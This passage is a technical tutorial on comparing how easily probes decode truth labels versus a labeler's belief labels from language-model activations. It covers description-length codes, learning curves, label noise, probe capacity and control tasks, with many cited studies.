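The data part of the description length is the number of bits needed to send the labels if the receiver already had the final probe. The model part is the number of extra bits needed because the receiver has to learn the probe.

Suppose the final loss in the example is 0.20 bits per label for both truth and belief. The data codelength is then 320 bits for each, which leaves a model codelength of 180 bits for truth and 350 for belief. Adding up each block's excess over 0.20 bits per label gives the same model codelengths. The excesses are 80, 40, 40, 20 and 0 bits for truth, and 80, 70, 100, 100 and 0 for belief.

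In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) use this area above the final loss to measure the description length of visual features that an image classifier could rely on. For each feature, they shuffle all the others so that only that feature predicts the label. Balancing the four combinations of truth and belief serves the same purpose here.

The split depends on which examples you use to measure the final loss. A linear probe with 4,096 weights can usually fit any 1,600 labels perfectly, so its loss on its own training labels may be close to zero. Nearly all of the 500 or 670 bits would then count as describing the probe. In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) instead multiply $n$ by the final probe's loss on held-out examples, subtract the result from the total, and call the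 remainder the excess description length.

The two versions can differ greatly when the labels are random. Sending 1,600 coin flips takes about 1,600 bits, because training can't help a well-calibrated probe predict the next one. If the final probe has memorized them all, its training loss is zero, and the first version assigns all 1,600 bits to the model. The held-out loss is still about 1 bit per label, so the second version assigns roughly no bits to the model. The first version measures how much information the weights had to absorb, and the second measures how much of it helps with new questions. For truth and belief I would trust the held-out version more, because a reporter is meant to answer questions that nobody has labeled. Its value can be negative if the probe overfits, but Donoway and colleagues prove that it is non-negative on average as long as no training step is expected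 to increase the loss on new data.

The sender transmits only labels, not weights, so it is not obvious that the model cost measures the bits needed to describe the model. Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, treated the online code as encoding both the labels and the network, since the receiver ends up with both. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, formalized this idea. They considered all the weights that a training algorithm could produce from fixed inputs as the labels vary. They proved that, on average, the model cost calculated from training loss is at least the number of bits needed to identify which of these weights the algorithm did produce.

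The theorem requires the final network to fit its training labels well, without the weights practically identifying those labels. Nobody can check this condition directly for realistic networks, but violations are sometimes visible. Among 99 image classifiers, Yang and colleagues found three whose model description length came out negative. All three were badly underfit, with fewer than 25% of their training labels right. A heavily regularized probe could fail in the same way. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) uses the same subtraction and describes it as useful and easy to calculate but not rigorous. It is safer to treat the total as the main result and the split as a clue to where a difference comes from.

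### The variational code

The **variational code** does charge for the weights, but only for as much precision as they need. Before seeing any labels, the sender and receiver agree on a prior $\alpha$, a distribution over possible weights. Training then finds a second distribution $\beta$, which covers weights that all predict the labels about equally well. The codelength is

$$L^{\text{var}} = \text{KL}(\beta \,\|\, \alpha) + \int \beta(\theta)\, L_{p_\theta}\, d\theta$$

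The first term is the codelength of the model. It equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of $\log_2(\beta/\alpha)$ over weights drawn from $\beta$. The second term is the codelength of the data. It equals the average of $L_{p_\theta}$ over the same distribution of weights, where $L_{p_\theta}$ is the log-loss codelength of all $n$ labels for a probe with weights $\theta$.

For one weight, suppose the prior is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$, and $\beta$ is normal with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$. The weight costs

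$$\log_2\frac{\sigma}{s} + \frac{s^2 + \mu^2 - \sigma^2}{2\sigma^2 \ln 2} \text{ bits}$$

With $\sigma = 1$ and $\mu = 1$, specifying a weight to within about 0.5 takes 1.2 bits, and specifying it to within about 0.1 takes 3.3 bits. A weight that has no effect can keep its prior distribution, which takes 0 bits.

The sender still has to transmit a particular set of weights, but the bits-back argument justifies counting only some of the bits this takes. The sender uses a string of random bits to draw the weights from $\beta$. Once the receiver has the weights and the labels, it can work out $\beta$ and recover the random bits. Those bits could have carried another message, so we subtract them from the description length.

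Voita and Titov used a version of this code that removes unneeded units from a neural network probe during training, so you can inspect the probe that remains. The online code is easier to use because it works with an ordinary probe and needs no change to the loss.

### What Voita and Titov found

Their main experiment used ELMo's activations for about 950,000 words of text. One set of labels gave each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, from a list of 45 tags. The other set gave each distinct word a random tag from the same list, and used that tag wherever the word appeared. The probe was a neural network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units.

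| ELMo layer 0 | Part of speech | Random tag for each word |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93.7% | 96.3% |
| Variational codelength | 163 kilobits | 267 kilobits |
| Online codelength | 173 kilobits | 302 kilobits |
| Units left after pruning | 406–33–49 | 427–214–137 |

Accuracy is higher for the random tags, as expected for layer 0, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence. That vector is enough to look up a memorized tag, but not to tell whether "run" is a noun or a verb. The random tags also have a longer codelength, because memorizing thousands of arbitrary tags takes a more complicated probe. The last row of the table gives the number of inputs and the number of units in each hidden layer that survived pruning. With the 45 outputs included, the pruned probe has about 17,000 connections for parts of speech and 127,000 for random tags.

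Voita and Titov repeated the comparison in ten settings, combining one or two hidden layers with five widths. At layer 0, accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight settings, while both codelengths were shorter for parts of speech in all ten. The ranking of ELMo's other two layers by accuracy also changed with the random seed, but their ranking by codelength did not.

This is good evidence that the order is stable when the gap is large. The codelengths were less stable. Across the ten settings, the online code for parts of speech stayed between 163 and 173 kilobits, but the code for random tags ranged from 275 to 438. Truth and predicted belief may be much closer together than grammar and random tags. If shrinking the probe changes the codelength for one of them as it did for random tags, a difference like 500 versus 670 bits could depend on the chosen probe width.

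The two codes sometimes disagree. In a second set of experiments, Voita and Titov compared ELMo with a copy whose upper layers had random weights. One task was to decide whether two phrases refer to the same thing. At layer 2, the online code was shorter for the trained model (55 kilobits, against 65 for the random one), but the variational code was slightly shorter for the random model (54.3 kilobits, against 56.8 for the trained one). Blier and Ollivier had found a much larger discrepancy on images. Their best variational code for the 60,000 labels of a set of handwritten digits took 22.2 kilobits, and their best online code took 4.1. Voita and Titov suspect that the earlier work used a poor variational method. Whatever the cause, it makes sense to calculate both codes and to be suspicious of a difference that appears in only one.

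### Normalizing by label entropy

To correct for class balance, you can compare each codelength with the label entropy $H(y)$, the average number of bits needed per label if you know only the proportions of "yes" and "no". In the earlier case, where the truth labels are balanced and 90% of the belief labels are "yes", the baselines for 1,600 questions are 1,600 bits for truth and 750 bits for belief. If the online codes take 500 bits for truth and 400 for belief, the activations help much more with truth even though its code is longer, because the truth code is 31% of its baseline and the belief code is 53% of its own.

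The normalized codelength is

$$\frac{L}{n\,H(y)}$$

A value of 1 means using the activations didn't shorten the code. You can also report the number of bits saved, $n\,H(y) - L$. Blier and Ollivier point out that the average saving can't exceed the mutual information between inputs and labels, the amount by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.

The baseline is slightly too short because the receiver doesn't know the label proportions. Learning them takes roughly $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 n$ bits, or about 5 bits for 1,600 labels. The uniform first block is a bigger problem, because it uses 100 bits for 100 belief labels that should need about 47. You can account for both by rerunning the online code with a probe that gets no activations and using the resulting length as the baseline.

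Entropy doesn't correct for noise. If a labeler presses the wrong key at random on 5% of otherwise balanced questions, encoding each label takes at least 0.29 bits on average, or about 460 bits over 1,600 questions, however well the model predicts the labeler. These bits belong to the data part of the code. Reporting that part separately is useful here because a belief code that is longer only in its data part may just reflect a careless labeler.

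Published ratios need to be compared with care because researchers define them in opposite ways. Voita and Titov divide the uniform codelength by the measured one, so a higher ratio means more compression. *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025) does the same in a study of how models represent the sounds of words. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025), in *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations*, measured how easily a probe could recover a person's gender from each layer's activations for a short biography. Their formula divides the online codelength by the uniform one, but they interpret higher values as more compression, which fits the inverse ratio.

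Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, report bits per label rather than a ratio. They tested whether the words that various explanation methods rank as most important reveal if a model took its answer from the prompt or from memory. They reported codelength alongside their main measure, mutual information, because mutual information has no penalty for complexity and overfits easily.

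### The cost of belief given truth

Because a labeler's beliefs mostly match the truth, a low codelength for belief may come almost entirely from the model's representation of truth. To check this, you can give the receiver the truth labels in advance and measure how many bits it then takes to send the belief labels.

Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) developed this kind of comparison in *Rissanen Data Analysis* to test which extra information makes a dataset easier to model. They run the online code with and without an extra input, and count the input as helpful if it makes the code shorter. For questions such as whether a picture contains more cubes than spheres, the code got shorter, as expected, when they gave the network the number of cubes and the number of spheres. On a harder set of questions about Wikipedia articles, answers to simpler sub-questions also helped, but mostly before the network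 was good at the task. Perez and colleagues suggest this is partly why some earlier studies, which looked only at final performance, found little benefit.

Let $T$ be the truth labels and $B$ the belief labels. The conditional codelength $L(B \mid h, T)$ comes from an online code whose probe takes both the activations $h$ and the truth label as input. The baseline is the entropy of belief given truth. If the labeler is wrong on 10% of the true statements and 10% of the false ones, this entropy is 0.47 bits per label, or 750 bits for 1,600 questions. A conditional codelength of 740 bits would mean that the probe extracted almost no information from the activations about which questions the labeler gets wrong. A codelength of 300 bits would mean that the labeler's mistakes are fairly easy to decode from the activations.

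Sending truth and then belief delivers the same information as sending them in the opposite order, so for ideal codes

$$L(T \mid h) + L(B \mid h, T) = L(B \mid h) + L(T \mid h, B)$$

Rearranging this shows that $L(B \mid h) - L(T \mid h)$ equals $L(B \mid h, T) - L(T \mid h, B)$. With ideal codes, truth and belief therefore rank in the same order whether or not each is conditioned on the other. Real probes satisfy the equality only approximately, and a large violation suggests that one of them is missing some of the available information.

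If the truth label $T$ is added to a linear probe as one more input, the probe's score becomes $w \cdot h + aT + b$. The label can shift the threshold, but $w$ has to be the same for true and false statements. Suppose one direction in the activations marks questions that the labeler gets wrong. Movement along it should push the prediction toward "no" on a true statement and toward "yes" on a false one, which a single $w$ can't do. Fitting separate weights for true and false statements solves the problem, but the probe then has twice as many weights to learn. Bob's rule about capitals might not need separate weights, because the model could represent "most populous city" along a direction of its own.

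### Choices that change the result

Every measured codelength is an upper bound on the shortest possible one, because a better code might exist. The difference between two measured codelengths therefore doesn't bound the difference between the shortest possible ones. If the procedure suits truth labels better than belief labels, that alone will make truth labels appear to have a shorter codelength.

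The **prior** matters most for the variational code. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2025) notes that the minimum codelength depends on a choice of prior that may be arbitrary. For example, the earlier weight with $\mu = 1$ and $s = 0.1$ takes 3.3 bits when the prior's standard deviation is 1, but 5.9 bits when it is 10. Both sets of labels need the same prior, but sharing one doesn't make the comparison neutral. A prior that favors a few large weights gives an advantage to whichever answer depends on a few activations. Shaw and colleagues prove that some priors for transformers, the type of network behind current language models, come within a constant of the best possible compression as the network grows. However, that constant can be large compared with a difference of a few hundred bits between two probes.

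They also show that the optimizer can miss a much shorter description. They trained a small transformer to decide whether a string contains an odd or even number of 1s. A solution they built by hand took about 870 bits to describe, while ordinary training with the same variational objective, starting from random weights, ended at 2.8 million bits. Both solutions were perfect on the training data, but only the hand-built one also worked reliably on longer strings. The problem is milder for a linear probe with an ordinary penalty on large weights, because the training loss has no bad local minima. The strength of the penalty and when training stops still affect the online code, so it's best to tune them separately for truth and belief, with the same search and budget.

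The **block schedule** can shrink a difference or hide it altogether. If the first block in the 1,600-label example ends at 400 instead of 100, both codes use 400 bits for it, and the totals become 660 bits for truth and 740 for belief. The gap shrinks from 170 bits to 80, although the probes have not changed. Voita and Titov ended their first block after 0.1% of the data, which was about 950 words. With 1,600 questions, 0.1% would be fewer than two. Perez and colleagues started with 64 examples and multiplied the total by a constant factor at each later block end, which is more sensible for a small dataset.

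A probe with thousands of weights tends to be far too confident when it is trained on a small early block of 64 examples. A single label to which it assigns a probability of 0.001 adds about 10 bits to the codelength. Grünwald and Roos describe the extreme case, in which a predictor uses the label frequencies so far as its probabilities. After three "yes" labels in a row, it assigns "no" a probability of zero, so if the next label is "no", the codelength becomes infinite. Adding half an imaginary example of each label raises that probability to 1/8, and the "no" then adds only 3 bits. For neural networks, Bornschein and colleagues hold back 10% of the available examples at each stage and use them to scale the network's confidence up or down. Without a step like this, a difference in codelength may only reflect a difference in overconfidence.

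The order of the questions and the random seed also affect the result. Perez and colleagues average over five seeds and report the standard error. To reduce the dependence on one type of probe, they let the sender train several types and use whichever encodes the next block best. The sender has to tell the receiver which type to use. With four types of probe and five blocks, this adds only 2 bits for each block after the first, or 8 bits in total.

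**Activation scaling** can change the description length without changing the information in the activations, so it is easy to overlook. If you multiply every activation by 10, a linear probe needs weights a tenth as large to make the same predictions. Under a fixed normal prior, this has the same effect on the variational codelength as making the prior ten times wider. In the online code, it weakens any penalty on large weights and changes how fast an optimizer learns.

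Truth and belief probes read the same activations, so rescaling all the activations affects both probes. But scale can still favor truth if the model represents it along a direction with large variation and represents belief along one with small variation. On the raw activations, truth then needs smaller weights and usually fewer examples. Standardizing each activation to the same variance can narrow that advantage, and full whitening, which also removes correlations between activations, can eliminate it. Neither raw nor normalized activations are the correct choice in general. A reporter trained directly on the raw activations would benefit from the larger variation, while one that normalizes them first might not. Reporting codelengths for both shows whether truth has a shorter codelength because of how the model arranges the information or only because its signal is larger.

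## Counting the labeled examples a probe needs

A codelength summarizes a probe's learning curve in one number. The curve plots the probe's average loss on new questions against the number of labeled training examples. Comparing a curve for truth labels with one for belief labels shows how many examples a probe needs to learn each kind of label and how low its loss eventually gets.

### Drawing the two curves

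The first step is to set aside test questions that no probe trains on and mark the ones in the disagreement set so that they can be plotted separately. The next is to choose training sizes that grow by a constant factor, since going from 20 examples to 40 usually changes more than going from 820 to 840. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) used 20 sizes between 2 and 1,024 on 113 classification tasks. At each size, two probes train on the same random subsample of questions, one with the truth labels and one with the belief labels. An unusually easy subsample helps both probes, so the difference between their losses tends to vary less than either loss alone.

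Repeating this with new subsamples makes it possible to plot an interval around the average difference. *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (Whitney, Song and colleagues, 2020) used four to eight repeats per size. Linear probes train quickly, so 20 or more are usually practical. The intervals become too narrow at the right-hand end of the curve because the subsamples overlap. Two random subsamples of 800 questions from a pool of 1,600 share about 400, and two subsamples of all 1,600 are identical. The spread between them therefore shrinks to zero, even if a different pool would have given a different answer. Resampling the test questions captures part of the missing uncertainty, but the rest can only be measured with a second pool.

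Tuning is hard with few examples. Kantamneni and colleagues used six-fold cross-validation for 13 to 128 examples, and held back a fifth of the data for larger sets. At the smallest sizes, most of their methods scored perfectly on the validation examples, so the choice between them was arbitrary. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, fixed the settings in advance instead. Any labels used for tuning count toward the number the probe needs.

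### Codelength as an area

Write $L(n)$ for the average loss, in bits, of a probe trained on $n$ labels. In the online code, each label is a new question for the probe that has learned from all the labels before it. If the probe retrains after every label, the expected codelength of $N$ labels is therefore

$$\sum_{n=0}^{N-1} L(n)$$

which is the area under the learning curve from 0 to $N$. Retraining only at block ends turns the curve into a staircase, with each loss held constant until the next block. If the curve is falling, the staircase lies above it, so coarser blocks give a longer code.

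The area under each curve depends on how many labels you use. Suppose both label sets take 1 bit per label for the first 100 labels. After that, belief takes 0.5 bits per label, because the probe relies on a surface cue that matches most of the labeler's answers and never improves on it. Truth takes 0.8 bits per label until label 400 and 0.2 bits from then on. The curves cross at label 400, but the truth code is 90 bits longer at that point, and the totals don't become equal until label 700. Belief therefore has the shorter code at 600 labels (350 bits against 380), but truth does at 1,600 (580 against 850).

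Whitney and colleagues found such reversals in real data when they compared ELMo's layers on part-of-speech labeling. Their comparison keeps the labels fixed and varies the activations, but the arithmetic is the same. Layer 0 had the shortest code with 461 examples but by far the longest with 474,838, at 92,403 nats against 52,649 for layer 1.

Curves can also cross at training set sizes typical of work on language models. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model needs an external tool to answer a question. With 90 examples, the AUROC was 0.894 for Qwen3-4B and 0.882 for the larger Qwen3-14B. With 900, it was 0.948 for the 4B model and 0.957 for the 14B model. These gaps are only about 0.01, so you would want to check that they hold across many subsamples.

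### Fixing the target instead of the dataset

Whitney and colleagues propose choosing a loss $\varepsilon$ that counts as solving the task, and then measuring what it takes to get there. Their **ε sample complexity** is the smallest number of examples that reaches the target:

$$\min\{\,n : L(n) \le \varepsilon\,\}$$

Their **surplus description length** is the area between the curve and the target:

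$$\sum_{n=0}^{\infty} \max(0,\; L(n) - \varepsilon)$$

Once the probe is good enough, further labels add nothing to the surplus, so collecting more data doesn't change the result. In the example with 1,600 labels, a threshold of 0.25 bits gives the following surpluses.

| Labels sent | Truth, bits above threshold | Belief, bits above threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 75 | 75 |
| 101–200 | 35 | 65 |
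| 201–400 | 30 | 90 |
| 401–800 | 0 | 80 |
| 801–1,600 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 140 | 310 |

Among the sizes tried, the sample complexity is 400 examples for truth and 800 for belief. Truth could have reached the target anywhere from 201 to 400 examples, and belief anywhere from 401 to 800, so the true ratio of belief to truth might be barely above 1 or almost 4. Whitney and colleagues narrow these ranges by searching again within the interval where the loss crosses the threshold. The search assumes that more data never makes a probe worse on average. If that assumption is wrong, the loss at the first crossing may have dropped below the threshold by chance.

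At a threshold of 0.15 bits, neither probe succeeds within 1,600 labels, so the surpluses are at least 260 bits for truth and at least 430 for belief. These lower bounds don't show which surplus is larger, whereas comparing ordinary codelengths would have produced a ranking anyway.

A drawback of this approach is that the result depends on $\varepsilon$. With the crossing curves, belief reaches 0.5 bits after 100 examples and truth after 400. At 0.25 bits, truth still needs 400 examples, but belief never reaches that threshold. It's better to report results for a range of thresholds than to pick one. If the two label sets differ in class balance, it's fairer to set each threshold as a fraction of the label entropy.

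Donoway and colleagues avoid choosing a threshold by measuring excess description length relative to the final probe's own held-out loss. This excess equals the surplus over the best achievable loss, minus the number of labels times the gap between the final probe's loss and that best loss. A probe that stops improving early, while its loss is still high, can therefore have a misleadingly small excess. For the crossing curves, the excess is 50 bits for belief and 260 for truth, although the belief probe's final loss is much worse. Interpreting the excess therefore requires the final loss as well.

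### Why a short description needs few examples

Description length and sample size are connected because there are few short rules. At most $2^k$ rules can have descriptions of $k$ bits or fewer, so a short rule is unlikely to fit many examples by luck.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, state the standard bound. Suppose a learner picks the shortest rule that fits all $n$ training examples, and the correct rule takes $k$ bits to describe. Then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

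$$\text{error on new examples} \le \frac{k \ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}$$

A rule with error rate $e$ fits $n$ random examples with probability $(1-e)^n \le \exp(-en)$. For a rule of $\ell$ bits whose error exceeds $(\ell \ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta))/n$, this probability is at most $\delta\,2^{-\ell}$. By Kraft's inequality, these probabilities add up to at most $\delta$ over all such rules. The chosen rule is no longer than the correct one, so $\ell \le k$.

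For an error of at most 5% with 95% confidence, about 340 examples are enough to learn a 20-bit rule and about 2,800 are enough for a 200-bit rule. The bound assumes that training and test questions are drawn independently from the same distribution, that the labels follow the rule without noise, and that someone fixed the description language before seeing the data. Ordinary probe training violates at least one more assumption, because logistic regression doesn't search for the shortest rule. The bound gives only a sufficient number of examples, so a rule with a long description might still be easy to learn. A difference in codelength therefore makes a difference in sample size plausible but doesn't guarantee one.

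Some evidence suggests that the connection holds for real networks. Yang and colleagues, who proved the theorem about the online code's model cost, trained 540 image classifiers and found a correlation of 0.92 between that cost and the gap between training and test error. But these were whole networks rather than probes, and their labels were not chosen to resemble truth and belief.

Donoway and colleagues analyze tasks made up of separate components, and their analysis also fits a labeler with several unrelated misconceptions. If a task has 20 equally common components, a learner needs 72 random examples on average to see each one at least once. If the components are misconceptions and the labeler errs on 10% of questions, the probe needs about 720 labeled questions to see them all, even if one example is enough to learn each. Learning truth could take far fewer if the model represents it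 along a single direction.

### Difference in means and logistic regression

The number of examples also depends on how you fit the probe. A difference-in-means probe subtracts the average activation of the negative examples from that of the positive ones, and uses the result as its weight vector:

$$w \propto \mu_{+} - \mu_{-}$$

Logistic regression adjusts all the weights to reduce the loss. With 50 examples and 4,096 weights, it can usually separate the training data perfectly in infinitely many ways, and the penalty on large weights determines which of these solutions it finds.

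A simplified model shows what determines the sample size for a difference in means. Suppose the two class means are a distance $\Delta$ apart, and the activations scatter around them with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of $d$ directions. With $m$ examples, half from each class, the cosine similarity between the estimated direction and the correct one is roughly

$$\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{\Delta^2 + 4d\sigma^2/m}}$$

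With $d = 4{,}096$ and $\sigma = 1$, a separation of 8 gives a similarity of 0.40 after 50 examples. A separation of 4 needs 200 examples to reach the same similarity. If the separation between believed and disbelieved statements is half that between true and false ones, a belief probe needs four times as many examples as a truth probe, although each uses exactly one direction. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so the absolute numbers are only illustrative.

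Logistic regression can handle that unevenness better. If the difference in means points partly along a direction with large irrelevant variation, logistic regression can learn to tilt away from it, given enough data. In *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026), which trained on 80% of its true and false statements, logistic regression was among the most accurate probes, while difference in means was less accurate but still reasonable. Marks and Tegmark, in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), found the two about equally accurate, but the difference in means identified directions with more influence on the model's output. It makes sense to draw curves with both methods, because if truth needs fewer examples under only one of them, the advantage may come from the fitting method.

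### How few examples truth probes have needed

*Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi et al., 2026) estimated directions for correct answers from 50 multiple-choice questions, using five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Each question supplied one correct answer and usually three wrong ones, so "50 examples" meant about 200 labeled activations. Logistic regression on the same activations came within 2.1 percentage points of the difference in means for every model and task. Doubling the number of questions didn't help. Accuracy on science questions stayed at 60.6% for one model and fell from 67.8% to 65.6% for another.

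The probe's performance plateaued at a low level with fifty questions. When it judged single answers to science questions, its AUROC was 0.693, compared with 0.578 for the probability the model assigned to the answer. Agreement between two linear methods doesn't rule out a better probe, though Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the mean captures all the information available from 50 examples. The count also applies to only one kind of question, because the directions for science questions and for TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, were nearly perpendicular in most of the models. A probe for truth in general would therefore need examples of each kind.

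The choice of negative examples mattered more than their number. Armstrong and colleagues found one direction by comparing correct answers with wrong answers, and another by comparing correct answers with no answer. The second was several times more consistent across questions, but it mostly indicated that some answer was present. On Gemma-2-2B it picked the right option 27.6% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the first.

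Tyagi and Heimersheim trained probes on as few as one to ten positive examples, to detect spam and to detect answers in which a model under pressure contradicts what it says when asked neutrally. With so few positives, using hundreds or thousands of negative examples instead of an equal number raised the AUROC of the best probes by about 0.05 on average. With 50 to 150 positives, the benefit almost disappeared. A labeler's mistakes are also a rare class, so adding questions that the labeler got right may help a little when there are few mistakes to train on. Reporting how many examples of each class each probe was trained on, as well as the total, keeps the comparison fair.

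### When careless labels look like a hard belief

Random labeling mistakes make belief look harder to decode. They raise the probe's final loss, and even a 5% error rate prevents the probe from reaching a threshold of 0.25 bits, however clearly the model represents the belief.

Label noise also slows learning. If a fraction $\rho$ of the labels is flipped at random, each class average includes some examples from the other class, and the expected difference in means shrinks to $1-2\rho$ times its original length. Its direction stays the same, so a difference-in-means probe tolerates random noise fairly well. *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (2015) derives an equivalent classifier from a loss function designed for such noise. But the shorter difference is harder to estimate, so the probe needs about $1/(1-2\rho)^2$ times as many examples, which is 1.6 times as many for 10% noise and 2.8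 times for 20%. Excess description length subtracts the final loss, which removes the increase in final loss caused by noise but not the effect of slower learning.

You can estimate the noise by asking the labeler some questions twice. Someone who slips independently on 10% of questions will contradict themselves on 18% of the repeats. You can then flip truth labels at random at the estimated error rate and redraw the truth curve. If it matches the belief curve, carelessness explains the gap. Kantamneni and colleagues flipped up to half of their training labels but tested on clean ones, which isolates the effect on learning. They didn't use validation scores to choose between methods in these experiments, because the validation labels were corrupted too.

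Truth labels, by contrast, are accurate but expensive. In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on correct labels and on cheaper "weak" labels from a much smaller model. They assumed that a correct label costs ten times as much as a weak one. With a budget worth 65 correct labels, buying only weak labels worked best and gave 70% accuracy. With a budget worth 257, the best mix was 90% weak labels and gave 77%. With a budget worth 4,097, buying only correct labels worked best and gave 87%. At the same prices, the 800 belief labels in the earlier example would cost as much as 80 truth labels. Truth would therefore need half as many labels as belief, but they would cost five times as much in total.

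These results come from updating the model itself, so they don't give the number of examples needed for a probe on frozen activations, but they show how much that number can depend on the setup. On a broad test of knowledge, 1,024 correct labels didn't reliably elicit the knowledge in Llama-3 8B, while 256 elicited most of the knowledge in the 70-billion-parameter version. Adding two solved examples to the prompt raised accuracy by up to 5 points for the same budget, probably by making the task more prominent in the activations. Prompting the model for what is true could give truth a similar advantage over belief, which is another reason to train both probes on identical prompts.

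## Varying the size of the probe

A learning curve keeps the type of probe fixed and varies the number of training examples. A capacity sweep instead varies the size of the probe to find the smallest one that can decode each set of labels. Some labels can't be decoded by any linear probe, however many examples it is trained on.

### What to vary

The **number of inputs** is the easiest thing to restrict. Principal component analysis finds the directions along which activations vary most, and a probe that reads only the top 10 has 10 input weights instead of 4,096. This restriction favors whichever label lies along the directions of greatest variation. A probe can also read a single attention head, one of the components in each layer that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. In a typical 7-billion-parameter model, a head outputs 128 numbers. Mendozza and Søgaard (2026),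 in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, ran linear probes for truth on the residual stream and on single heads, and the results for single heads were particularly encouraging, so decoding truth doesn't always require a wide input.

**Sparsity** limits how many of the probe's weights can be nonzero. The number a probe needs depends on the choice of coordinates. Rotating the activations doesn't change the best linear probe's score, but a direction that used one coordinate may then use all 4,096.

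**Rank** can be varied only for probes with several outputs. A linear probe that chooses between 45 parts of speech has a weight matrix with 45 rows, and limiting its rank to 10 restricts it to 10 directions. A yes-or-no probe has one row, so its rank is always 1. A probe that predicts which of the four combinations of truth and belief applies has four rows, so its rank can be varied, and rank 2 is enough if truth and belief lie along two separate directions.

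**Hidden width** and **depth** let the probe learn boundaries that aren't straight. With one hidden layer, the probe computes

$$p = \sigma\big(v \cdot \text{ReLU}(Wh + c) + b\big), \qquad \text{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$$

Each row of $W$ is a hidden unit, which computes a linear score and replaces negative values with zero. On 4,096 inputs, each unit adds 4,098 numbers to fit. (Pruning under the variational code picks the width automatically, whereas a sweep sets it by hand.)

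**Regularization** keeps all the probe's weights but constrains them, for example by penalizing large ones. Regularization strength is a less intuitive scale than width, but it varies smoothly, so it can provide intermediate steps between a linear probe and a small network.

### Plotting score against capacity

The main plot shows held-out loss, as a fraction of label entropy, against probe capacity on a logarithmic scale. It compares two probes at each capacity, one trained on truth labels and one on belief labels, using the same questions. A second pair of curves shows the results for the disagreement set alone. If the sweep varies probe width, regularization should be tuned separately for each width and each label set. Otherwise a wide probe may do worse than a narrow one merely because it overfits.

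You can then read off the smallest probe that reaches a chosen loss, just as you can read off the smallest number of examples from a learning curve. The curves for truth and predicted belief can also cross, as learning curves can, if a surface cue makes belief easier for the smallest probes to decode.

Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020), in *Pareto Probing*, argue for reporting the whole curve because either end alone gives unhelpful results. They call a probe Pareto optimal if no other probe in the comparison is both simpler and more accurate. When they looked only for simple probes, the best input for labeling parts of speech was a code that identified only the word. It beat BERT because a very simple probe can't use much more than a word's identity. When they looked only for accuracy, the task became building the best possible tagger, which is ordinary engineering. For truth and belief,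 rules like Bob's "does the hypothesis contain *not*?" will do suspiciously well at the simple end of the plot.

Pimentel and colleagues also measure the complexity of linear probes and neural networks on the same scale. They train each probe on shuffled labels and record its accuracy on those training examples. Since shuffled labels have no pattern, this accuracy measures how much the probe can memorize. The area under the frontier gives a single score, which they recommend reporting only alongside the frontier itself.

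### Control tasks and selectivity

A more common check scores the probe on new examples of a task that only memorization can solve. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced the random word tags that Voita and Titov later used to test codelength. They call predicting these tags a **control task**, and define **selectivity** as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control. These are their results for ELMo's first contextual layer:

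| Probe | Part of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

Shrinking the probe from 1,000 hidden units to 10 lowered accuracy by a tenth of a point on the real task and 12 points on the random one, so nearly all of the removed capacity was useful only for memorizing. Dropout, a popular method that randomly blanks out parts of the probe during training, didn't reliably help. But small probes aren't always enough. For predicting which word each word depends on grammatically, a probe with one hidden layer got 92.3%, compared with 89.0% for a probe without one.

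Random tags work as a control because a word keeps its tag whenever it recurs, so what a probe memorizes in training still applies in the test. Questions about truth usually appear only once. If you shuffle labels among unique questions, even an enormous probe will score at chance on new ones, because nothing it memorized applies to them. Bortoletto and colleagues' shuffled labels would therefore catch test questions leaking into the training set, but they provide little evidence of how much a probe can compute.

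A better control keeps some structure and randomizes the rest. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether transplanting an activation from a model's written reasoning would succeed. Activations from earlier positions succeeded more often, so a probe could have scored well by recognizing the position. One control gave all activations from a position the same random label. Another shuffled the real labels among activations from the same position. The real probes beat the second control by an average of 0.284 AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so position alone did not explain their performance.

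The same method works for belief labels if they are shuffled separately among the true statements and among the false ones. The shuffled labels agree with the truth as often as before, but no longer indicate which questions the labeler gets wrong. If a probe does no better on the real belief labels than on the shuffled ones, it has decoded truth rather than belief.

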